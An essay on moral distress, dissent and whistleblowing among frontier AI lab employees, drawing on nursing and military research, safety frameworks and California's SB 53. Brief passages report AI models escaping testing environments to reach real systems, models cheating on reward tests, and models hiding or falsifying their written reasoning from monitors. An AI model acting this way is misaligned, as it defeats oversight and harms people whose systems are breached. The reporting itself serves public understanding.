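# Moral distress and dissent channels for employees of frontier AI labs

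## What moral distress, dissent and whistleblowing mean in an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some employees think their lab is taking risks it should not take, and they have to decide whether to keep quiet, object to a manager, report to a regulator, speak in public or resign. People often confuse the terms for this situation, most of which come from nursing ethics, organisational research and employment law. Moral distress is a state an employee experiences, dissent and whistleblowing are actions an employee takes, and retaliation is something the employer may do in response.

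### Moral distress

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, writing about nurses. In Jameton's definition, a person suffers moral distress when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it nearly impossible. Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *Moral distress*, give the example of a nurse who believes that continued aggressive treatment is only making a dying patient suffer, but who has no authority to resist the physician's order. Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, where someone does not know which principles apply, and from a moral dilemma, where two clear principles support incompatible actions.

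Later writers loosened the definition. Of the 58 papers in Brown and Solbakk's review, 25 tie distress to institutional constraints, 19 include internal constraints, such as a lack of courage, and 14 use broader definitions that can include uncertainty and conflict. Brown and Solbakk propose a different change that matters more for AI labs. They replace what a person *knows* to be right with what the person *takes* to be right, because a false belief feels the same as a true one held with equal confidence. They compare this to fear, since a person can be truly afraid of something that poses no threat.

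*The moral significance of moral distress*, a companion paper, explains that Jameton used the stronger word because he treated distress as a symptom of moral failure in the institution. On that reading, an employee's distress is a sign that something is wrong with the lab. Brown and Solbakk's reading allows that the employee may be mistaken instead, so distress alone doesn't show whether the lab is at fault.

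### Dissent, whistleblowing and retaliation

Dissent is disagreement with a decision, even a lawful one that followed every procedure. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The most common scholarly definition comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which treats whistleblowing as a form of dissent in which current or former members disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to do something about them. "Immoral" could cover almost any serious disagreement about safety.

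In practice, a narrower distinction between dissent and whistleblowing is more useful. A dissenter claims that a decision is wrong, while a whistleblower claims that someone broke a rule or that people are in danger. These claims need different responses because an investigator can establish whether someone broke a rule by reading the documents and interviewing the people involved, but those methods can't establish that a launch decision was unwise. That requires a second look by people who understand the technology.

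OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. Reports of misconduct lead to fact-finding and a conclusion about whether a violation occurred. "AI safety concerns" lead to a review to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI expressly does not consider this review a formal investigation. The boundary is unclear, though, because OpenAI lists noncompliance with its own safety framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct. The same skipped test could therefore be handled through either process, depending on whether someone skipped it intentionally, which the person reporting it often cannot know.

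Retaliation is adverse treatment because someone raised a concern. OpenAI counts attempted dismissal, demotion and harassment as retaliation, along with subtler acts such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. It excludes honest feedback and performance management. Some such exclusion is necessary, because raising a concern should not make a person immune from criticism of their work. But it leaves the hardest cases unresolved, because a poor review that follows a complaint looks much the same from outside whatever the manager's motive.

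### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published account of which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model passes a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic uses filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and security controls. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, finds that companies also typically set out when they will test, who will oversee the process and how they will update the policy.

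The companies write these rules and can change them. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it changed this policy too. Some safety experts praised OpenAI's revised framework for its clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

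California has made part of this law. *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic addresses these risks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes the latter as voluntary. So a statute may cover only some of a lab's promises.

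### One launch, three versions

In a hypothetical case, an evaluation engineer at a large California lab tests new models for dangerous abilities before launch. After a competitor announces a product, management brings the launch forward, and the engineer gets nine days for work that the engineer thinks needs six weeks. The engineer objects, but the launch goes ahead.

- Version A: the launch breaks a statutory duty. In the framework it published under SB 53, the lab promised a full test of the model's hacking ability before any launch, and it skipped part of that test.
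- Version B: the launch breaks only the company's safety framework. The lab made the same promise in a voluntary policy, and no statute requires the test.
- Version C: the launch breaks nothing. The lab ran every test that its documents call for. The engineer thinks those tests are too weak for this model and judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

In version A, a report to someone who can act is whistleblowing under any definition. In version B, it is still whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense, though the law may not cover it. Version B may become version A if the lab tells the public that it followed its policy. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

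Version C starts as dissent. It moves towards whistleblowing if the engineer has evidence of a specific and serious danger, because some statutes protect reports of such dangers even when no one has broken a rule. The engineer's distress could be equally strong in all three versions.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what the engineer can do after losing the argument. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it by complaining, arguing or proposing something better, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation rather than obedience, makes people put off exit and try voice first.

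Voice is more effective when exit is possible, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. In the example, a resignation would remove one of the few people able to tell whether the tests were any good.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose output affects people whether or not they belong. A dissatisfied customer can avoid a product by switching brands, but an engineer who resigns from an AI lab is still affected by the model. Hirschman thought a person in that position might stay for fear that things would get worse without them, or leave and continue to object from outside.

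Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon announced the resignation on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Earlier leavers had given similar warnings, but this time key staff still at Anthropic used voice without exit. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes as new their public endorsement of the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few weeks later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should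 be run like nuclear plants. Cases like these are a poor guide to what employees usually do, because people who leave quietly, or stay and keep silent, do not make the news.

### How labs differ from hospitals and armies

Most research on moral distress concerns nurses and other health workers, and much of the research on moral injury, a related idea, concerns soldiers, so its lessons apply only partly to AI lab employees.

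The nurse in Brown and Solbakk's example can see the patient suffering, whereas the evaluation engineer is mostly worried about harm that has not happened and may never happen. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn of severe and possibly irreversible harms, but note that experts disagree about their probability and that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". But in summer 2026, as Huamani recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Such incidents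 give an objector specific events to cite, though they do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

Employees of AI labs also have fewer outside rules to appeal to than nurses, who have a licensing board and a professional code, or soldiers, who have military law. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks "are not yet regulated". *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with a hypothetical company that finds its new model can carry out damaging cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, misrepresents the test results and launches the model. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this broke any law. California's SB 53 narrowed the gap a few months later, but an analysis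 for the State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attacks in the hypothetical would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, which would not meet that threshold on its own.

Giving a warning can also cost lab employees money, because they often hold a large part of their pay as equity in the company and the warning may hurt the company. In May 2024, news reports revealed more direct financial pressure at OpenAI, which was pressing departing staff to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

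Secrecy in an AI lab can make safety disputes harder to resolve. Anthropic has described plans for several clearance levels and for permissions that limit each role to the data it needs, to reduce theft and other insider risks. There are good reasons for these limits. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. But an engineer who is worried about safety may know one set of test results and not the others that management relied on, and cannot show the results they have seen to an independent expert to find out whether the worry is justified.

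The last difference is the belief that a less careful rival would take one's place. Anthropic makes this argument about itself as a company, saying that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. An employee can reason the same way about quitting, expecting a replacement to object less. Hospitals rarely defend a risky treatment by arguing that another hospital would do it worse. The argument may be correct, but every lab can make it at the same time, and Coxon complained that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. Anthropic has put one check on the argument. When a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight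 body, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

### Why a company may overrule a sincere objector

Sincerity is not evidence of being right, as Brown and Solbakk's comparison with fear shows. The engineer may have misjudged the tests, or may not know about a safeguard that another team has built. Delay also postpones the benefits of frontier AI, which Bommasani and colleagues expect to be large in medicine and other fields. In a large company, some sincere person will probably object to almost any launch. If each objector had a veto, the most worried employee would decide every time, regardless of how good their reasons were.

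OpenAI asks employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That seems a fair test, but engineers often cannot see the debate, and the people who made the decision are also best placed to describe how well they made it.

How far the argument applies depends on the version. In version A, managers may answer that the engineer has misread the statute, but if the engineer has read it correctly, the managers' good intentions do not excuse the launch. In version B, the company can change a rule it no longer believes in, which at Anthropic requires the board's approval and publication of the new text by the day it takes effect. Keeping the rule and ignoring it is much harder to defend. Management has the most discretion in version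 C, where the engineer can reasonably expect a hearing from someone who understands the tests, an explanation of the decision, and no punishment for having asked.

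## How moral distress is recognised and measured in medicine and the military

Jameton's definition of moral distress describes a blocked decision rather than a feeling. Morley, Ives and colleagues point out in *What is ‘moral distress’* (2017) that, read literally, the definition could apply to a nurse who feels fine. The nursing researcher Judith Wilkinson added feelings to the definition in 1988, after interviewing 24 nurses who described anger, frustration and guilt when something stopped them from acting on their moral decisions. Most later definitions combine a cause with a feeling, which makes the two hard to measure separately.

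Anger and frustration are fairly easy to recognise, but Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, think the feelings that threaten a person's integrity are harder to see. Nurses may feel belittled, unimportant or unintelligent, and they often keep quiet because talking about it means admitting they are powerless. Colleagues looking after the same patient may not be distressed, which isolates the person further. Epstein and Delgado don't think these colleagues are morally insensitive, since a different case might upset them just as much. The absence of visible distress in a team is therefore weak evidence that a decision was sound.

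### Moral residue and the crescendo effect

Distress often outlasts the situation that caused it. Jameton called the lingering part "reactive distress" in 1993. Webster and Baylis gave it its present name, moral residue, in 2000, by which they meant what people carry from times when they seriously compromised themselves or let others compromise them. In 2009 Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric combined distress and residue in a model called the crescendo effect, which drew on interviews with nurses and physicians.

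Epstein and Delgado illustrate the model with Mr Jones, an 82-year-old nursing home resident with dementia who kicks and punches the staff, three of whom have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are confident that he needs some sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, play the problem down. The nurses' distress rises as the weeks pass. When he has a stroke and goes to hospital, their distress drops sharply, but not to zero, because nobody acknowledged their concern or acted on it. The next similar case reminds them of this one, and each episode adds a little to the residue of distress.

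Epstein and Hamric expect people with accumulated moral residue to become numb to moral problems, object more forcefully, or burn out. Numbing is the easiest to miss, because someone who no longer notices moral problems also stops complaining about them.

The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and Epstein and Delgado themselves call it preliminary. If residue accumulates, experienced staff should on average report more distress than new staff, but survey results are mixed. *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* (Fujii, Katayama and colleagues, 2021) found a weak positive association between years of clinical experience and distress. *Psychometric testing of the Swedish version of the measure of moral distress* (Fischer-Grönlund, Brännström and Isaksson, 2023) found no significant difference in distress between three groups of hospital staff divided by years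 at their workplace.

Neither result is a good test, because years of work don't show how many distressing episodes someone has had, and people who reached breaking point may have quit before anyone surveyed them. *Adverse Moral Selection* identifies a related gap in the research, which describes how moral residue affects a person but not how its build-up affects a workforce. If the people who care most leave first, as Hirschman feared, average distress could fall while the organisation got worse.

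### How broad should the definition be?

The philosopher Carina Fourie thinks Jameton's definition leaves out too much. *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress* (Fourie, 2017) describes a nurse caring for a terminally ill child whose parents insist on aggressive treatment. If the nurse is sure the treatment should stop but cannot stop it, Fourie calls the result constraint-distress. If neither the nurse nor the parents know whether it should stop, and not knowing troubles the nurse, she calls it uncertainty-distress. Fourie counts both as moral distress. People care about moral distress because it may indicate harm to patients and because it harms staff, and both can happen when nobody is sure what to do.

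*A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress* (Campbell, Ulrich and Grady, 2016) lists six kinds of distress that the traditional definition misses. They include mild distress, distress felt only on later reflection, and distress over bad moral luck, such as a psychiatrist's anguish about something a patient did that the psychiatrist could not control. The paper defines moral distress to include any negative feeling about oneself that comes from perceived involvement in something morally undesirable.

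In *Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress*, Morley, Bradbury‐Jones and Ives (2020) interviewed 21 critical care nurses in the United Kingdom and defined moral distress by three conditions: a moral event, psychological distress, and a direct causal link between them. The event may be a constraint, but it may also be a tension, conflict, dilemma or uncertainty. Jameton seems to have moved in this direction too. About thirty years after the original definition, Jameton described moral distress as a moment of ambivalence and thought that it tends to fade once the person chooses and acts.

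Critics think definitions like these cover almost any unpleasant feeling at work. In *A Misunderstanding of Moral Distress*, Wocial (2016) calls Campbell, Ulrich and Grady's version "diagnostically and analytically meaningless", because it amounts to feeling bad about being caught in a bad situation. One of their examples is a junior surgeon who gets too many complex cases, worries about harming patients and isn't sure what to do. Wocial asks whether the surgeon's problem is one of conscience or confidence, and argues that if it is moral distress, it comes from an internal constraint, which the existing definition already covers.

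Fourie proposes keeping the broad term but recording each cause separately, and warns against combining them into one total. Nurses usually have less say over treatment than physicians, so they may have more constraint-distress, and a total would hide that. Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives accept this proposal and add a practical reason for the broad term. Some hospitals now have consultation services for moral distress, and staff whose distress falls outside the definition might not get help. Wocial would prefer a different umbrella term, perhaps "a troubled conscience", with moral distress as one kind of it. Although they disagree about the term, both sides want to keep constraint separate from other causes.

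I am less sure that separate categories solve the problem of breadth.

 

The broad definition excludes tiredness and dislike of a manager only if someone can say what makes an event moral. Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives define moral events as moral tension, moral conflict and so on. Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel (2024) point out in *Overestimating prevalence* that this risks being circular. They also give the example of a professional overwhelmed by work, who may fear for patients' safety or may simply have too much to do. Asking people which events they find morally troubling helps only partly. In an earlier study by Oelhafen, some midwives found late-term abortions distressing, while experienced midwives did not generally regard abortion as a moral issue.

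In the earlier example of the evaluation engineer, the cause of the distress affects what would relieve it. An engineer who is sure that the tests are inadequate, but whose manager overrules the objection, has constraint-distress. An engineer who can't tell whether the tests are good enough has uncertainty-distress, which more information or a second opinion might end. Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives also worry that the narrow definition encourages people to see themselves as the only ones who know what is right, when their colleagues may sincerely disagree. This is a danger in AI, where experts disagree about how large the risks are.

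### How the MMD-HP works

Most surveys still use the narrow definition, which attributes moral distress to constraint. In *Mapping the conceptualisation, contributing factors and interventions of moral distress*, a review of research in Africa, 17 of 30 papers used this definition. The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP), a widely translated questionnaire, uses it too.

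The MMD-HP descends from a 2001 scale for intensive care nurses. Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues revised a later 21-item version of that scale using data from 22 previous studies (*Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*, 2019). According to Forster, Byrne and colleagues (*Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version*, 2026), the revision deleted three items, merged four into two and added eleven, which brought in team-level and organisation-level causes.

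The scoring works as follows:

1. The respondent reads 27 short descriptions of situations in healthcare.
2. For each one, the respondent rates how often it happens, from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently), and how distressing it is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very).
3. The researcher multiplies the two ratings, which gives each item a score from 0 to 16.
4. The researcher adds the 27 item scores, which gives a total from 0 to 432.

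A hypothetical nurse might answer four of the items like this:

| Situation | Frequency | Distress | Item score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having to care for more patients than is safe | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Continuing aggressive treatment of a dying patient because nobody will decide to stop | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fearing retribution for speaking up | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Feeling pressure to ignore a colleague's unreported medical error | 0 | 4 | 0 |

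These items add up to 18. If the other 23 add up to 53, the nurse's total is 71. Under the instructions in *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)*, an online version of the questionnaire, respondents rate how distressing a situation would be even if they have never experienced it. The last row scores zero because multiplying by a frequency of zero removes these hypothetical answers from the total.

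Multiplying frequency by distress also gives rare events little weight. A devastating event that happened once would probably score 1 × 4, the same as a very frequent but only mildly distressing one. A person whose distress came entirely from one terrible decision could have a total of 4 out of 432. This may be acceptable in a hospital ward, where similar cases recur, but it would poorly measure distress about a single model launch.

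The items fall into four groups. Eight concern the system, such as staffing and costs, six concern the patient's treatment, seven concern relations within the team, including bullying and fear of retribution, and six concern how the team deals with patients and families. Researchers can report these groups separately, which partly answers Fourie's objection to totals. They still cannot separate out distress caused by uncertainty, because the questionnaire defines moral distress as a result of constraints or barriers.

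A shorter instrument, the moral distress thermometer, has one question, on which respondents rate their work-related moral distress over the past two weeks from 0 to 10. In the German study of intensive care nurses, thermometer and MMD-HP scores correlated at about 0.6, so nurses who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, with many exceptions.

### What the surveys have found

Fujii and colleagues gave the MMD-HP to physicians and nurses in nine departments of four Japanese hospitals. They distributed 415 questionnaires and could use 308. The mean total score was 98.2. People who were considering leaving a clinical post because of moral distress, or had considered it in the past, averaged 113.7, compared with 86.1 for those who never had.

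Two studies found the same pattern in other professions. Chen, Lillemoe and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons*, surveyed the surgical division of a large cancer centre in Texas. Pohjola, Grauman and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*, recruited Swedish dietitians through their professional association, social media groups and personal contacts.

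| Study | Respondents | Typical total | Considering leaving | Not considering leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fujii and colleagues | 308 physicians and nurses | Mean 98.2 | 113.7 (now or in the past) | 86.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 45 surgeons | Median 61 | 182 (now) | 59 |
| Pohjola and colleagues | 211 dietitians | Median 71 | 120 (now) | 62 |

The differences are large, but the samples vary a lot in quality. Only 45 of 233 surgeons replied, and the figure of 182 comes from four people. Nobody knows what share of the dietitians who saw the invitation answered it. The bias could go either way, because distressed people may be more willing to fill in a survey about distress or may be too busy to do so.

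Pohjola and colleagues also estimated that each additional point was associated with 1.6% higher odds of considering leaving, which compounds to a little more than double the odds over 50 points. The estimate barely changed when they adjusted for workplace type, experience and education, though their checks suggested that the rate may not be constant across the scale.

The Japanese result is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. People considering leaving at the time of the survey had a mean score of 113, against 96 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). The clear difference was between people who had thought about leaving in the past and those who had not. The survey question also specified leaving *due to moral distress*, so respondents had already made the causal connection the researchers wanted to test.

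Authority seems to protect people less than Jameton's account would predict. *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* notes that earlier studies found more moral distress in nurses than in other health workers. But the Japanese physicians averaged 104 and the nurses 97, a difference that could easily be chance. Trainee surgeons in Texas had a median of 59 and senior ones 65, also not a significant difference. The top complaint among both the Japanese physicians and the nurses was having to follow a family's insistence on aggressive treatment, a constraint that physicians face despite having more power than nurses.

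Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed threshold defines a high score. The scale goes up to 432, but a person would reach that only by experiencing all 27 situations very frequently and finding every one very distressing, so a score of 100 is not as low as it looks. Pohjola and colleagues cite averages ranging from 67.8 in the Swedish validation study to 142.4 among intensive care nurses. Scores are more useful for comparing similar groups than for deciding whether a particular person needs help.

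All these surveys were cross-sectional, meaning each person answered once, so they cannot show whether distress makes people want to leave. Someone who has already decided to go may remember the job more harshly, and understaffing could cause both the distress and the wish to leave. Oelhafen and colleagues think ordinary work stress is a serious alternative explanation, because low autonomy and poor support can also make people leave their jobs. The MMD-HP cannot rule this out, since it multiplies ratings of the event and the distress into one score, which cannot show how one affects the other. Oelhafen and colleagues would measure the two separately, along with working conditions.

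Fischer Grönlund, Isaksson and Brännström (2023), in *Moral distress thermometer*, found the highest scores among Swedish hospital staff who had considered leaving a post but stayed. They averaged 3.73 out of 10, compared with 1.92 for those who had left a post and 1.64 for those who had never considered it. The Texas surgeons showed a similar pattern, with medians of 111.5, 58 and 57 in the same order, although only three of them had left a post. Leaving may have relieved the distress, or the people who left may have been different to begin with or found better jobs. Following the same people before and after they moved would help to separate these explanations.

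### Moral injury

Military research began with more extreme events. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay treated Vietnam veterans and described in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994) how betrayal by their commanders had damaged them. He later defined moral injury as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Under this definition, a person can suffer moral injury without having done anything wrong.

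*Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (Litz et al., 2009) puts more weight than Shay did on the person's own conduct. It examines the lasting effects of doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. A soldier who kills a civilian by mistake may conclude that only a bad person could have done it, and then withdraw from anyone who might say otherwise. Shame is central to this account, whereas the veterans Shay described had above all lost the ability to trust. Researchers now use "moral injury" for both kinds of harm.

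The main scales reflect this double meaning. The Moral Injury Events Scale, which Nash and colleagues published in 2013 after testing it on US Marines, has nine statements about transgressions and betrayals. Some describe what happened and others how much it troubles the person, so the scale mixes cause and effect, much as the MMD-HP does. The 14-item Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which Litz and colleagues published in 2022, measures only the effects, with one group of items for shame and another for loss of trust.

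Researchers mostly estimate prevalence by counting events. For *Moral Injury in U.S. Combat Veterans*, Wisco, Marx and colleagues (2017) used the Events Scale with 564 veterans from a national sample. About 11% reported transgressions of their own, about a quarter transgressions by others, and about a quarter betrayal. The share with a lasting injury is presumably lower, since many people go through such events without lasting injury.

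*Occupational Moral Injury and Mental Health* (Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg, 2018) pooled 13 studies and found modest links between exposure to potentially morally injurious events and poor mental health. Exposure accounted for about 9% of the variation in symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 5% in depression and 2% in suicidality. As with the hospital surveys, these correlations do not establish the direction of cause.

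Neither the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR, nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists moral injury as a mental disorder. In 2025 the Association widened a DSM category from "religious or spiritual problem" to "moral, religious, or spiritual problem". Clinicians can use this category to record why someone needs attention, but it is not a diagnosis of illness. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* discusses a possible disorder, which neither manual has adopted. PTSD is a recognised diagnosis and its symptoms can include guilt and shame, but the DSM requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, so a bitter dispute over a launch would not qualify.

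Researchers disagree about where moral distress ends and moral injury begins. *Physicians’ Distress Related to Moral Issues and Mental Health* followed physicians for three months after a wave of COVID-19 and found that moral distress generally fell while moral injury persisted, which suggests that the two are distinct. But *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury* argues that the line between everyday moral stress and rare injurious events broke down in the pandemic. It argues that moral injury in healthcare typically came from the accumulation of many smaller stressors, rather than from one extreme event as in war.

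### Which causes could apply to AI work

The MMD-HP's items about the organisation and the team apply most easily to an AI lab. An engineer with nine days for six weeks of testing is in much the same position as a nurse with more patients than is safe. Lab employees could also fear retribution for speaking up, see someone break a standard without feeling able to report it, or feel that managers put productivity ahead of quality. None of these causes requires a patient. System-level causes also scored highest among the Swedish dietitians, whose distress seemed to have more to do with how their employers organised care than with decisions about dying patients. Engineers are probably more like these dietitians than like intensive care nurses.

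The items about treatment translate badly to AI labs. Prolonging a dying patient's suffering, failing to relieve pain and giving families false hope all involve an identifiable patient, and most lab employees have no equivalent. Exceptions may include staff who review conversations with suicidal users or investigate how someone used a model to hurt people. The MMD-HP also leaves out things that could trouble lab employees in particular, such as secrecy, or doing a job well while doubting that anyone should be building the product.

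Shay's account of moral injury fits AI labs better than Litz and colleagues' does. Someone who joined a lab because of its safety promises and then watched management abandon one could experience this as betrayal by a legitimate authority when the stakes are high, even if management had good reasons. Litz and colleagues' account would apply most clearly if a model caused serious harm that an employee could trace to their own work. The rates found in combat veterans are weak evidence of how often either kind of moral injury would happen in a lab.

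Making the MMD-HP valid for lab staff would take more than replacing "patient" with "user". Forster and colleagues translated it into German for the same setting and profession, and still had to revise five items after nurses tested the first draft. When Pohjola and colleagues gave the unchanged items to dietitians, the answers fitted the four groups of causes poorly, scoring 0.79 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The thermometer would need less adaptation, because its question mentions only work and not patients. But a lab would need to test the question on its own employees first, and the results would show how distressed staff were but not why.

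## What AI lab employees report about safety disagreements

No distress questionnaire has been tested on lab staff, so the evidence comes from interviews with AI developers in general and from public statements by current and recently departed lab employees. The interviews were systematic, but they mostly covered problems less severe than catastrophe. The public statements address catastrophic risk at frontier labs, but they don't come from a representative sample of employees.

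### Interviews with AI developers

In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) studied the moral ambivalence developers face when they must decide what to do and there are reasonable arguments for opposing choices. Vaast drew on two rounds of semi-structured interviews with AI developers, 55 in 2020 and 43 in 2023.

This is closer to what Jameton called a moral dilemma than to moral distress. A developer who sees good arguments on both sides may be unhappy, but nobody is stopping them from doing what they think is right, because they haven't decided what that is. Both rounds took place well before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have settled the question for some people.

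*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on social bias in AI, found constraints on ethical work. It drew on documents, case material and interviews with nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems. Many of them described weak enforcement of ethical standards. They often had to justify work on fairness in organisations that ran on deadlines, budgets and performance figures, and their good intentions at the start of a project weakened as it went on. Many wanted outside rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, as a safeguard.

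Nine interviews can show how institutional pressure works but not how common it is. Malone-Gawu also started from a theory about how power and institutions shape AI systems, so finding such pressure in the interviews is less surprising.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article that draws on earlier studies of developers, discusses the "problem of many hands", in which everyone who contributes to a product has an excuse for the result because someone else chose the data or approved the launch. The article argues that developers nevertheless see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. But they lack a strong professional community where they could submit their choices for scrutiny. An evaluation engineer at a frontier lab would have the same trouble, and secrecy would make it worse.

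Neither Vaast nor Malone-Gawu set out to study frontier labs, and few if any of their interviewees are likely to have worked at one. The findings about deadlines probably apply to frontier labs too, but those about powerlessness may not, because these labs hire safety researchers specifically to look for danger. That role could give the researchers more influence than other developers have, or make being overruled harder to bear.

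### What insiders told Axios

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the labs' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests.

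Mills describes two technical reasons for this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can teach it to cheat when cheating scores well. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option under debate was to keep future models for internal use. Employees who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

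OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to allow for more security. Anthropic has a reasonable point about internal use, since Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But the point is not very reassuring, because it implies that employees who worry about releases should worry about training too.

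The article is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside both companies, but poor evidence of how many people take each side. Mills does not name the sources, some of whom work outside the companies, and the companies together employ thousands of people. "Many employees" could mean most of the safety staff or a small part of the workforce.

Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes a 2025 article in *The Atlantic* based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The *Atlantic* article reported a breach of the rules of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. It also reported that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had told board members that Sam Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). These events date from 2023, however, and are more informative about a struggle among OpenAI's leaders than about ordinary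 staff.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025, according to Futurism. He announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, his letter to colleagues, he said the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, where people faced constant pressures "to set aside what matters most" (also quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

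Futurism called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". That seems fair, because a reader can't tell which decision, if any, Sharma had opposed. But he wrote that he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency mechanisms, which he meant to help the company live by its values, so he seems to have tried to change the company from within before he left.

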